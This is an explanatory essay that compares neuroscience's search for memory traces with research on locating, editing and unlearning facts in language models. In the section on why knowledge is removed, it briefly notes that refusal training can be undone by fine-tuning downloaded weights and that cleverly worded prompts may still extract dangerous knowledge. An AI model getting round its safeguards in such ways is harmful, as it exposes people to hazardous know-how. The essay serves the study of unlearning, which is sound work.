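# What neuroscience's search for memory traces teaches about locating and removing knowledge in language models

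## Memory traces in brains and stored facts in language models

An engram, or memory trace, is the lasting physical change that learning leaves in a brain and that later makes recall possible. Neuroscientists have looked for engrams for about a century by cutting out tissue, switching regions off for an hour and, more recently, reactivating the cells that fired while an animal was learning. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, also retains information from its training. A good one can answer "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower stands, although the question does not contain the word. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to find where such a model stores a fact and how to remove it permanently. They face many of the difficulties that neuroscientists faced, and can learn from that field's long record of mistakes.

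A language model has no lived past to remember, and taking part in retrieval does not make a component an artificial hippocampus. The logic of neuroscience's experiments may still carry over. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) argues for comparing experimental questions and leaving anatomy aside.

### Semon's engram

Richard Semon, a German zoologist turned memory theorist, introduced the word "engram" in 1904. *The Mneme* (Semon, 1921), the English translation of a later edition, defines an engram as an "enduring though primarily latent modification in the irritable substance produced by a stimulus". "Irritable substance" is an old term for living tissue that responds to stimulation, especially nerve tissue. Semon preferred a new word because "memory" suggests something conscious.

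His first example is a trusting young dog. Some boys pick up stones and throw them at it. Before that day the sight of a boy bending down had no particular effect on the dog; afterwards, usually for life, the sight alone makes it tuck in its tail and run. Semon wrote the case out as a small scheme. Let *a* be the sight of the stooping boy and *b* the blow of the stone, and let α and β be the excitations that they cause in the nervous system. At first *a* causes only α, and it takes *a* and *b* together to cause α + β. After the stoning, *a* alone causes α + β. Between the two occasions the excitement dies away completely and the dog seems to be back in its old state, yet something in it must have changed, and that something is the engram. Semon called the reawakening of an engram by a cue "ecphory". (He also believed that offspring inherit engrams, which later biology rejected. The definition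 does not depend on it.)

A latent engram has no visible effect, so an experimenter has to infer it from what the animal does when a cue arrives. If the dog suffers a brain injury and no longer runs from stooping boys, the injury may have destroyed the engram, or it may have left the engram whole but stopped the cue from reaching it. Doctors knew that damage to one area of the left hemisphere could suddenly make a right-handed person lose the memory for words. Semon thought such findings could mean either that the engrams reside in the damaged area or that the area is necessary for the ecphory of engrams that reside elsewhere. He rejected the idea that a single brain cell stores the sound of a single word.

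Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020) recount in *Memory engrams* that he would not guess at the molecular nature of the change, a task he thought hopeless with the knowledge of his day. They also distinguish an engram from a memory. An engram supplies the physical conditions from which a memory can emerge once the right cue reactivates it.

### The parts of a brain

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the nervous system. They pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses, a name the British physiologist Charles Sherrington gave them in 1897 (Brown, Bligh and Garden, 2021, *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*). According to most modern theories of memory, learning changes the strength of synapses.

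The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has areas that deal with sight, hearing and movement. Many researchers think its association areas, which combine information from several senses, store long-term memories. The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, is necessary for forming new memories of events and places. The amygdala, a small cluster of cell groups just in front of the hippocampus, is important for learned fear. The cerebellum, at the back of the head beneath the cortex, adjusts movement. Devan, Berger and McDonald (2018) note in *The Emergent Engram* that it is also essential for some simple learned reflexes, such as a conditioned blink.

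A single memory can involve several of these parts. When a mouse learns to fear a box where it was shocked, cells in the hippocampus may represent the box while cells in the amygdala represent the fear. Josselyn and Tonegawa call the connected whole an engram complex.

### How a language model completes a sentence

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces the same prompt, with "located" added before "in", through Ministral-3-8B, which splits it into eleven tokens: The, E, iff, el, Tower, is, located, in, the, city, of. Each token is converted to a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (34 in this model).

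A layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions to the current one, which is the only way for the vector at "of" to receive anything from "Tower". The feed-forward block works on one position at a time and transforms what is there. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes this running vector, called the residual stream, as a workspace where information accumulates.

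Beckmann also explains how a feed-forward block could hold a fact. In the phrase "Michael Jordan plays", attention brings the first name to the position of the surname. The block's first matrix detects that the two names occur together. Its second matrix has a row for that combination, which the block adds to the running vector, scaled by the strength of the detection. The block's output is Σ *hᵢwᵢ*, where *hᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *wᵢ* is its row. If the row for Michael Jordan points in the direction that stands for "plays basketball", the running vector acquires that information whenever the name appears. The example is idealised, because real models spread their features over many neurons. Attention also has its own matrices, which can do similar work, and *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) lists storage in feed-forward blocks and storage in attention as rival hypotheses.

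*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the usual three-step account of how a model completes a prompt like the one about the tower. First, early attention layers gather the pieces of the name into its last token, "Tower". Feed-forward blocks then add facts about the tower to the vector at that position. Finally, once information about the relation ("in the city of") has reached the last token of the prompt, attention at that token extracts the matching fact. After the last layer, the model scores the final vector against one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" scores highest.

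He and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies that last scoring step to the unfinished vector at every layer. At the token "of", the lower layers gave unrelated fragments such as "sorts" and "Nobody". Layers 19 to 24 gave "city", and from layer 25 to the top, all layers but one gave "Paris". "Paris" also led at the earlier token "in", from layer 23. The fragments don't prove that the fact was absent from the lower layers, because the scoring step is suited to finished vectors and could miss a fact present in another form.

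Weights are the entries of the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the temporary values that the model computes for one input, such as the vector that reads as "Paris" at layer 25. The link between the tower and the city must lie in the weights, since the prompt does not supply it. If a prompt did state the fact, a correct answer would not be evidence that the weights store it. Beckmann compares facts in weights to standing beliefs and features in activations to beliefs presently in mind. Semon's distinction between a latent engram and its ecphory is roughly the same.

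### What "the model knows a fact" means in practice

Researchers usually say that a model knows a fact when it gives the right answer to a prompt that does not contain the answer. A single right answer is weak evidence, so careful tests repeat the question and vary its wording. *KScope* (2025) sorts the results into five classes by consistency and correctness. A model may consistently give the right answer, consistently give a wrong one, vary among several answers that include the right one, vary among several that do not, or show no preference, which is the only class that counts as absent knowledge.

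The wording of a prompt can determine whether a language model produces a fact it has learned. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on invented countries and their capitals. In a preliminary stage, one copy saw its facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B."), while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. Both copies then had identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements, and both could complete the new statements almost perfectly. The researchers then tested them with a list-style prompt, "- Capital of X:", that neither copy had seen. The copy with the varied early training gave the right capital for 97.7% of the facts tested, while the other gave it for none.

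The second copy had still learned the capitals. When the researchers copied the activation vector just before the answer in a successful statement prompt into the failing list prompt, accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. Adding a single direction, the same for every country, raised accuracy to 92.1%. The copied vector could have carried the answer with it, but one direction cannot contain hundreds of different capitals. A wrong answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, much as the injured dog's calm is weak evidence that its engram is gone.

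### Storage, use and point of control

It is easy to confuse where a system stores a piece of information, where it uses that information to produce a response, and where an intervention can change the response.

Suppose a cook makes soup from a recipe in a notebook. The notebook stores the recipe, and the cook uses it at the counter while reading and measuring. Swapping the salt and sugar jars would change the soup without touching the notebook or interrupting the cook. Hiding the cook's reading glasses would stop the cook from making the soup, and returning them would let the cook make it again. An observer who knew nothing about kitchens might conclude that the recipe was in the glasses. Tearing the page out of the notebook might change nothing if the cook has a copy in a drawer.

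Experiments on language models can also confuse the place where a fact can be changed with the place where it is stored. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used an existing model-editing method, which changes weights directly to alter one fact, to move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome in the model Gemma-2-2B. The edited model completed the prompt with "Rome". This shows that changing those weights can control the answer, but it does not show that the model had stored "Paris" in them. When they compared the model's internal features before and after the edit, the features that were no longer active were concentrated at the last token of the prompt, in layers 15 to 25. This is better evidence about where the model had used the old answer than about where it had stored it. Salehjahromi and colleagues caution more generally that a strong causal effect may reveal an important step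 in a distributed process.

Work by Hochman and colleagues gives a reason for this caution. In two models of about eight billion weights each, they searched for the smallest sets of layers that had to process the name in a prompt before the model could produce the right fact. Most facts needed more than one layer, often layers that were not adjacent, and for most facts a different set of layers could also work. They suggest that an edit works when it changes a necessary step in the processing, wherever the fact is stored. Their experiments support this explanation but do not prove it.

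### Why anyone wants to remove knowledge

Training text comes largely from the web, and some of it is private, such as addresses, medical details and correspondence. Models sometimes reproduce such passages word for word, and European data-protection law gives people the right, under certain conditions, to have their personal data erased. Other text contains dangerous knowledge, such as how to make pathogens or break into computer systems. Developers train models to refuse requests for this knowledge, but it can remain in the weights, where a cleverly worded prompt may still retrieve it. Anyone who can download the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. Models also learn errors, including facts that were true at the time of training but are now out of date.

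The cleanest way to remove knowledge from a language model would be to train a new model without the text that contains it, but this is very expensive, and finding every relevant passage in the training data is hard. Researchers therefore work on model editing and unlearning. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge, ideally as if it had never been trained on that knowledge.

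The difference between storage and control matters more for some purposes than others. To correct the name of a prime minister, a developer needs only a point of control where an edit reliably replaces the old name with the new one. Removing a pathogen recipe requires more, because someone may search for whatever the edit left behind. Deleting knowledge precisely is also difficult. Salehjahromi and colleagues compared experiments on humans, macaques, rodents and language models, and found no demonstration in any of the four that an intervention had deleted one memory or association while leaving related knowledge unchanged.

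### A short timeline

- 1904: Semon introduces the word "engram".
- 1949: The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposes that a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another. Hebb himself called the general idea an old one, as Brown and colleagues point out.
- 1950: Karl Lashley, Hebb's teacher, reviews decades of failed attempts to find the engram by removing tissue, and brings Semon's neglected word back into use.
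- 1978: The psychologist Daniel Schacter and colleagues rediscover Semon's own work.
- 1984: David McCormick and Richard F. Thompson report that the cerebellum is essential for a conditioned blink.
- 2009: Sheena Josselyn and colleagues disrupt a fear memory in mice by killing selected cells in the amygdala.
- 2012: Susumu Tonegawa's group makes mice freeze in fear by reactivating, with light, hippocampal cells that were active during learning.
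- 2017: Researchers at Google publish the transformer.
- 2022: Kevin Meng and colleagues use causal tracing, which restores activations one site at a time, to look for facts in a language model, and then edit the weights.
- 2023: Peter Hase and colleagues find that the best place to edit a fact is often not the place that such tracing picks out.
- 2026: Salehjahromi and colleagues propose reversing the usual direction of influence, with experiments on language models supplying hypotheses to test in animals and eventually in people.

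## What an experimenter can do to a brain and to a language model

Whether a method from memory research works on language models depends partly on practical matters, such as how much of the system an experimenter can observe and what they can compare a result with. In most of these respects, language models are easier to study. Anyone with a model's weights can read them all, record every activation, make any change, and then restore the original from a saved file. A neuroscientist works on one living animal at a time and observes a small part of its brain, often after surgery. The animal also keeps learning throughout the experiment.

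| | Brain | Language model (weights available) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A sample of the neurons, often after surgery | Every weight and every activation |
| Reversibility | Lesions are permanent; drugs and light act temporarily, but the animal may learn in the meantime | Reloading the saved weights undoes any change |
| Copies | None | Any number, all identical |
| Controls | Other animals, with other brains and histories | A second model trained without the target data, where someone can define the data and pay for the training |
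| Change over time | The neurons active in a stable behaviour can change over days | None while the weights stay fixed |

### Access and repetition

Lee, Shim and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time visualization of mRNA synthesis during memory formation in live mice*, wanted to see which cells switch on a gene called *Arc* when a mouse learns to fear a box. Neurons switch this gene on within minutes of strong activity, and researchers use it as a marker for engram cells. The team bred mice in which each RNA copy of the gene carries up to 48 fluorescent proteins, and implanted a window above the hippocampus. They had to anaesthetise each mouse and image it four to seven minutes after the experience, because the signal was back to its usual level by 20 minutes. This procedure showed the activity of one gene in one patch of tissue. Controlling the cells as well requires further changes to the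 animal and its surroundings. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells*, an experiment on memory-guided behaviour, the mice had one added protein that shows when neurons are active and another that makes neurons respond to light, and they ran through a virtual world with their heads fixed in place.

In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming that was much easier to experiment on than a brain. Wilam could read all 147,456 neurons in its feed-forward blocks. A neuron here is one hidden unit, which may not be the best unit to study. To test whether a set of neurons mattered, Wilam used ablation, which removes the contribution of part of a model, and compared the damage with that from ablating 320 random sets of the same size. A neuroscientist would need at least 320 animals to make that many control lesions.

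However, a thousand copies of one model are still one subject. Rerunning an experiment on copies removes doubt about the measurement, but it can't show whether a model trained from different random starting weights would store the same fact in the same way. Wilam's results have this limit because they come from a single training run. By contrast, a result that holds in twelve mice has held despite some differences between their brains.

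Testing also affects an animal, because each test is a new experience. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which regular returns to a familiar environment sped up changes in hippocampal activity. But answering a prompt normally doesn't change a model's weights, so a researcher can ask ten thousand questions in any order, as long as each starts in a fresh context.

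These advantages require access to the model's weights. An outsider studying a commercial chatbot may be able to do little more than type questions and read the answers, which is less access than Lee's team had to a mouse.

### What interventions have achieved

Salehjahromi and colleagues compared nine kinds of intervention across three groups: humans and macaques together, rodents, and language models. They counted an intervention as demonstrated if it had worked in at least one setting, even if it was unreliable or had side effects.

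Researchers can change behaviour in rodents, primates and language models by broadly disturbing a memory system. They have selectively manipulated an identified memory-related state in rodents and language models, but not in humans or macaques, where drugs and electrical stimulation usually affect whole circuits. The comparison lists a lasting, targeted change to one association as demonstrated in language models, partially successful in rodents and not demonstrated in primates. Unlike brains, language models can also consult an external store of documents, which a developer can rewrite without changing the weights.

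No one has yet cleanly deleted a single memory from a brain or a language model, guaranteed that an edit to either has no unintended effects, or traced a complete causal path from one representation to complex behaviour. Salehjahromi and colleagues conclude that language models are ahead of brains in experimental access but not in memory itself. Their perspective article is based on published work, so its negative entries record what has not been demonstrated and do not prove that it is impossible. Still, if neuroscientists lacked only better instruments, language model researchers would probably have managed a clean deletion by now.

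### Sparse and overlapping codes

A likely reason is that memories share parts. Sharing is limited in the hippocampus because its code is sparse, meaning that only a minority of cells respond strongly to any one experience. In CA1, a subregion of the hippocampus, Lee and colleagues found *Arc* active in about 4% of cells when mice came straight from their home cages, and in about 23% after mice had learned to fear the box.

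Sparse sets of cells can still overlap. If two experiences each recruited a random 20% of the cells, a fifth of the cells in either set would also belong to the other. Lee and colleagues found that the cells active during fear learning and those active later in a different box overlapped about as much as chance predicts. The amount of overlap also differs between subregions. *Effects of Novelty and Temporal Distance on Postexperience Spike Patterns* examined rats' place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, across five rooms. Single place cells in CA1 had preferred spots in more of the rooms than those in CA3, the neighbouring subregion.

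Language models seem to share more heavily. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, start from the problem that one weight matrix supports many concepts at once. Their method estimates the part of a matrix *W* that belongs to a target concept and then subtracts it:

*W*⁺ = *W* Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Here Σ⁺ measures how strongly inputs about the target use each direction in the matrix's input space, Σ⁻ does the same for other inputs, and † marks a generalised form of division for matrices. With a single direction, the formula reduces to the fraction of squared activity along that direction that comes from inputs about the target. If that fraction is 90%, the method removes 90% of what the matrix does with the direction, both for the target and for any other concept that relies on it. The method can remove a direction without affecting other concepts only if the target alone uses it.

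Kwon and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, after training it on a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The model's score for exact memorisation of the target answers fell from 1 to about 0.03. Its score for general usefulness was 0.93, compared with 0.99 for a model that had never trained on the target authors. This modest loss is consistent with the absence of any perfectly selective deletion. Kwon and colleagues point out that biological engrams overlap too, so the contrast with the brain is one of degree.

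### Representational drift

A neuron that is active during a familiar task this week may be inactive during the same task next week, even though behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this gradual, cumulative change in how individual neurons respond representational drift.

In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings of hundreds of neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that had learned to turn left or right in a virtual maze. Of the neurons with a strong preference for one location in the maze, 60% changed their preference within two weeks and 80% within 30 days, although the mice performed as well as before. The researchers also fitted a decoder, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity that estimates where the mouse is. A decoder fitted on one day was less accurate the further the test day was from that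 day. One fitted to several days together did better than random drift would allow, so the changes were partly orderly. Small daily adjustments to the decoder's weights recovered most of the remaining lost accuracy.

Fear memories show the same pattern. The mice that Lee and colleagues trained kept freezing in the feared box, but the CA1 cells with active *Arc* in two sessions two days apart overlapped no more than chance. In the retrosplenial cortex, a region closely connected with the hippocampus, the overlap stayed above chance even for sessions four weeks apart. (Whether a memory moves from one region to another is a separate issue.)

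To test whether drift comes from small changes in a mouse's surroundings or behaviour, Daniel Dombeck's group at Northwestern University ran mice on a treadmill in front of five screens, with a controlled scent and constant white noise. Simmons (2025) reports in *Memories Of Places "Drift" In The Brain* that only 164 of 391 place cells (42%) had the same preferred spots on day five as on day one. The group's paper, *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025), reports that differences in surroundings or behaviour did not detectably alter the rate of drift, and that more excitable cells drifted less. This is fairly good evidence that such differences do not explain drift in the hippocampus. In vision, however, *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes part of the measured drift to changes in how animals sample an image.

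Drift varies in strength, and it may not be just gradual deterioration. Van der Veldt and colleagues found it strongest in the hippocampus and weaker in many sensory and motor areas. Bats on fixed flight routes keep remarkably stable codes. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) markedly reduced drift in CA1 by inhibiting cells in the dentate gyrus, which lies upstream of CA1.

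Because of drift, the cells an experimenter marks on Monday may not be the ones in use on Friday. If silencing them has no effect, the memory may depend on other cells by then.

A language model with fixed weights has no such problem. Its activations are a function of the input and the weights, *h* = *f*(*x*; *W*). If *x* and *W* are the same next year, *h* will be the same, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. A map of where the model processes a prompt therefore stays valid for as long as the weights do. (A chatbot may still change its answers, because its developer has replaced the model or the documents it consults.)

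A record of which neurons hold a piece of knowledge can go out of date when training resumes. Wilam followed 169 elements of the Python language, such as the "for" loop, through 35 saved versions of OpenCoder-1.5B, and at each version picked out the 5% of neurons that responded most to each element. For 16 elements, grammar fixes what comes next at certain points, so Wilam could measure the model's error there. The error stopped falling within the first 4% of training, but the neurons involved kept changing until the end. Only 14% of the neurons in the sets from the 4% mark were still in the final sets. In the final model, ablating the old sets did no clear harm beyond that of ablating random ones. Ablating the final sets cut the probability of the right next token by roughly a third in the median case, beyond the effect of random sets. The study covers only one model and one kind of knowledge,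 but it is a good reason to repeat any search for a fact after further training.

### A second model trained without the target data

A neuroscientist can't compare a mouse with an identical mouse that lacks one particular memory, such as the memory of a shock. A littermate that never received the shock is a useful control, but it has a different brain and has had different experiences. A language model developer can get much closer to this comparison by training a second model on the same data without the part that contains the knowledge being studied.

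*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) bases its definition of unlearning on this control. Let *D* be the training data and *F* the "forget set", the part whose influence should be removed. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of models as training from scratch on *D* without *F*, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below some tolerance τ. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so even two runs on identical data end in different models. The definition therefore compares distributions, and the unlearned model should look like a typical result of training without *F*.

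The control shows how much a model can answer without the target data. A model that had never read where the Eiffel Tower stands might still guess Paris, as a person might. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a control model often gave correct answers about invented authors who were not in its training data, because regularities in the remaining data made the answers predictable. Without the control, a researcher would probably count those answers as failures of unlearning.

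Comparing an edited network with one retrained without the data can also reveal that an intervention went too far. Kwon and colleagues made image classifiers forget one of ten classes and measured how much structure related to that class remained in their internal features. A network retrained without ever seeing the class scored 0.41. One popular unlearning method brought the score down to 0.04, about a tenth of that, which suggests it removed more than the network had learned from the class.

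The same comparison applies to skills. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission. After unlearning, the model may refuse to reproduce the solutions but still be better at mathematics because of them. If a model trained without the solutions lacks that extra skill, the solutions still influence the unlearned model.

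Retraining without the target data takes a full training run for each forget set, or several runs to see how much chance matters. This is usually impractical for the largest models, and outside auditors often can't see the training data, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes that need less computation: repeating only the last stage of training, retraining a smaller model, or using a version saved before the model was trained on the target data. None of these is equivalent to full retraining. The saved version, for example, also lacks everything else the model learned afterwards.

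Deciding what belongs in *F* is hard however much money a developer has. A list of one person's medical records has clear limits, but "knowledge of Stephen King" could mean his biography, his novels, quotations from them or reviews of the films. A developer who wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France must decide whether to also remove a sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Each choice produces a different control model. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) distinguishes removing the effect of exact data points from removing all the knowledge that someone could derive from them, and calls the second less well defined.

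For dangerous knowledge, even a perfect control may be the wrong standard. A developer might remove every document containing a pathogen recipe, yet a model trained on the remaining biology papers might still be able to work the recipe out. An unlearned model that could also work it out would still be dangerous, even though it matched its control exactly.

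## Choosing a test that shows whether the knowledge is there

After an experimenter damages part of a brain or changes some of a model's weights, the test used to check what remains largely determines what the experiment can localise. If a task allows several solutions, a subject can lose one and still succeed. A subject who fails one test of memory may also pass another, as neuroscientists learned from the patient H.M.

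### Patient H.M.

In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from H.M., a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. He took out much of the hippocampus along with the amygdala and some neighbouring cortex. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that H.M. could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. At home he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting better at them, and his mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was, even though he might have used it the day before. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of the psychologist Brenda Milner, he did not remember having eaten. His early memories seemed intact.

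An intelligence test would not have revealed H.M.'s memory loss. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but he scored 67 on a standard memory scale. Scoville and Milner remark that a casual observer would have found him relatively normal. An earlier patient with a psychotic illness had an equally large removal, and nobody recognised her memory loss at the time because she was so disturbed.

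Scoville and Milner tested ten patients. The eight with damage to the hippocampal region on both sides had some memory impairment. A patient who had lost only the amygdala and the tissue around it had excellent memory and normal intelligence. Memory therefore seemed separable from intelligence and dependent on a particular region. Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, adds that H.M.'s case could not show that the hippocampus alone was responsible, because Scoville had removed several structures together.

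Milner then gave H.M. a different kind of test. She asked him to trace the outline of a five-pointed star while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror, which is awkward for anyone at first. He learned the skill within ten trials and retained it over three days, but at the end he did not remember having done the task before. A researcher who had used only this test might have concluded that his memory was fine.

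As Squire recounts, this result led to a distinction between declarative memory, which is conscious knowledge of facts and events, and several nondeclarative kinds, such as skills, habits and simple conditioned responses. The nondeclarative kinds depend on other structures, including the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, a group of cell clusters deep in the brain, so asking where memory is located was too broad a question. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that H.M. received verbal instructions every time he did the mirror task, so his performance also drew on explicit knowledge. This is a good reason not to treat skill and knowledge as wholly separate, but hearing the instructions again each day can't easily explain why he kept improving.

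The choice of test also misled researchers who worked with animals. After Scoville performed the same operation on monkeys, they could still learn tasks that H.M. could not, so the operation appeared to affect the two species differently. One of these tasks was visual discrimination, in which the animal has to learn which of two things to choose. Monkeys learn this gradually over hundreds of trials, and researchers eventually realised that they were forming a habit, which does not depend on the medial temporal lobe. Researchers did not find a memory impairment like H.M.'s in monkeys until the 1970s, when they used a task based on a single exposure.

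### Why a maze is a poor test for localisation

In the decades before H.M., much of the evidence on where memories are stored came from rats in mazes. Karl Lashley trained rats, destroyed parts of their cortex and concluded that the amount of damage mattered more than its location. But a rat can find the food in a maze by looking at landmarks, following smells, feeling the walls and floor, or repeating a series of turns. If it loses one of these methods, it can still use the others.

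Suppose a rat uses four kinds of cue, each handled by a different part of the cortex. If any one cue is enough, destroying any single part will have no visible effect, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that none of the parts matters. If each cue helps a little, a small lesion anywhere will do slight harm and a large one will do more, just as if the memory were spread evenly through the cortex. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* gives a later explanation of Lashley's results along these lines, in which a small lesion removes only a few of the many links between stimuli and the rat's turns.

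Curtis (1936) reviews an early study by the psychologist Willard Small, who marked the junctions of a maze with small red pegs. Removing the pegs after training did not disturb the rats, and blind rats could learn the maze too. Small concluded that vision plays no part in the maze habit. His results show only that a rat can manage without vision, since a sighted rat may still use its eyes.

Carr (1917) tested the influence of a maze's surroundings. When he rotated the surroundings around the maze, two rats without a sense of smell made errors in 75% of trials. When he rotated the maze and surroundings together, they made errors in only a third, so the maze's position in the room evidently mattered to them. Yet the disturbance almost vanished when Carr repeated the first test, so the rats had quickly found another way to manage or had learned the new arrangement. He found much the same in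 normal rats. An experimenter who destroyed the tissue needed for one cue and tested a week later could miss the effect altogether.

Walter Hunter, an American psychologist, tried to build a maze with fewer cues. ConductScience's *Double Alternation Spatial Maze* describes his 1929 design, which had equal distances between turns, only right-angle turns and carefully machined surfaces, so one left turn should have felt like any other. Weidman's *Neuropsychology and hereditarianism* (1999) recounts how Hunter used evidence on the senses to criticise Lashley in 1930. Hunter argued that stimuli guided the rat at each stage of its run, and he rejected the idea of a central engram that "unwinds" like a "Victrola record" (a gramophone record) once the rat is in the maze. He thought Lashley's data did not require a new theory of how the brain works.

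Hunter also doubted that mazes measured anything stable about a rat. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology* (Gruevska, 2022) describes a study by Hunter and a colleague named Randolph. Lashley's Dutch critic Frederik Buytendijk cited it as showing that a rat slower than another at learning a maze was often faster when the experiment was repeated. Lashley replied that Hunter and Randolph had tested only normal adults, which differ little from one another, so chance could easily change their order. Among rats with lesions, he wrote, scores on two mazes had reliability coefficients of 0.85 to 0.95. His reply answers the charge of unreliability but not Hunter's other criticism, that a rat with lesions could do consistently badly because it had lost some of its senses.

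Buytendijk repeated Lashley's experiment with at least 20 operated rats and published largely similar results in 1932. He watched each animal's behavior as well as counting its errors. All the operated rats had lost fine coordination. They were less active in the maze, and some reacted far too strongly to noise while others hardly reacted. One lay on its side to drink milk from a tube. When this rat ran around a room, its path and speed matched those of healthy rats, but its movements did not flow smoothly into one another, which a table of times and errors would not have shown.

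Buytendijk also doubted that anyone knew exactly what the operation had destroyed. Lashley burned away tissue, and Buytendijk argued that the heat could damage cells beyond the visible wound without the damage showing under a microscope. He thought this made it almost impossible, in so small a brain, to match a lesion to a change in behaviour. His objection applies both to claims that memory has a definite place and to Lashley's claim that it does not.

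Error counts could mislead even for healthy rats. In one of Buytendijk's tests, nine of ten normal rats learned a new route within about 25 attempts. The tenth needed more than 40, which gave it a poor learning score, but it then ran the route 60 times in a row without a mistake, so it plainly knew the way by the end.

### A narrower test

Results from other tasks suggest that the maze was part of Lashley's problem. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley include a table of earlier findings that lists a correlation of 0.86 between the size of a lesion and errors in learning a maze with eight blind alleys. Pattern vision showed no sign of a correlation with lesion size and depended instead on whether the lesion had reached a critical area.

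Conditioning gives an experimenter still more control. *Principles of Animal Psychology* (Maier, 1964) contrasts it with mazes because in conditioning a specific stimulus controls the response. A puff of air makes a rabbit blink without any training. If a tone regularly comes just before the puff, the rabbit learns to blink at the tone too, and the experimenter can test the two blinks separately after a lesion. If the rabbit no longer blinks at the puff, its reflex is damaged, and the experimenter can't infer anything about its memory from its failure to blink at the tone. If it still blinks at the puff but not at the tone, the reflex works, so the loss must lie in what it learned or in its hearing, and the experimenter can check hearing separately. Even then, the result doesn't show whether the lesion destroyed the engram or only blocked its use.

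The result of a narrow test may hold for only one kind of learning. Maier warns that relying on one type of test creates needless conflicts between theories. Experiments on conditioned reflexes alone would have given a poor idea of what H.M. had lost.

### Recall, recognition and savings

There are three common ways to test whether a memory remains. In recall, the subject has to produce the information, for instance by naming what was for lunch. In recognition, the experimenter presents the information and the subject has to identify it as familiar or correct. Savings are the share of the original learning effort that a subject is spared when learning something again:

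savings = (original trials − relearning trials) / original trials

If a rat needed 20 trials to learn a maze and 8 to relearn it after an operation, its savings are (20 − 8) / 20 = 60%. If it needed all 20 trials again, its savings would be zero. Savings can reveal a memory when recall and recognition fail, because the subject doesn't have to answer correctly at the start or recognize the task.

Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, report, for example, that H.M. made no progress in 215 trials on a maze with 28 choice points, which comparable people mastered in fewer than 25 trials. They then covered most of the maze, leaving a very short route, and he took 155 trials to run it three times in a row without an error. When they retested him after gaps of up to six days, he relearned the route with "marked savings". He still made at least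 one mistake on every day of retesting, so a test that required perfect performance would have shown no memory.

The same formula works with errors in place of trials. Milner and colleagues showed H.M. increasingly complete drawings of 20 objects and animals, starting with fragments, until he could name them all. He made 21 errors. An hour later he did not remember the test but made only 11 errors, which gives savings of (21 − 11) / 21, or 48%. Ten healthy men averaged 78%. Milner and colleagues point out that healthy people can remember the names from the first round and use them as guesses, so they may not have been doing the same task as H.M. Some of H.M.'s improvement may also have come from general practice with sketchy drawings, which a second set with new objects would have measured.

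Researchers have since used relearning to test whether a language model has really lost knowledge. Most tests of models, however, resemble recall or recognition.

### Laboratory and realistic tests of model editing

A researcher can let a language model answer a question freely, which is close to recall. In a scored completion, the researcher supplies the correct answer and measures how well the model predicts it, token by token, which is closer to recognition and usually easier. Studies of model editing long relied on scored completions. Yang, Sun and colleagues investigated how much this had inflated the results in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025).

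One study used six editing methods to correct answers that small language models had got wrong, on 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. With the usual laboratory scoring, the edits succeeded about 96% of the time. When the models had to answer as they would for a user, the average success rate for Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5%. On an older benchmark called ZsRE, the average across three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% when only the method of testing changed, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

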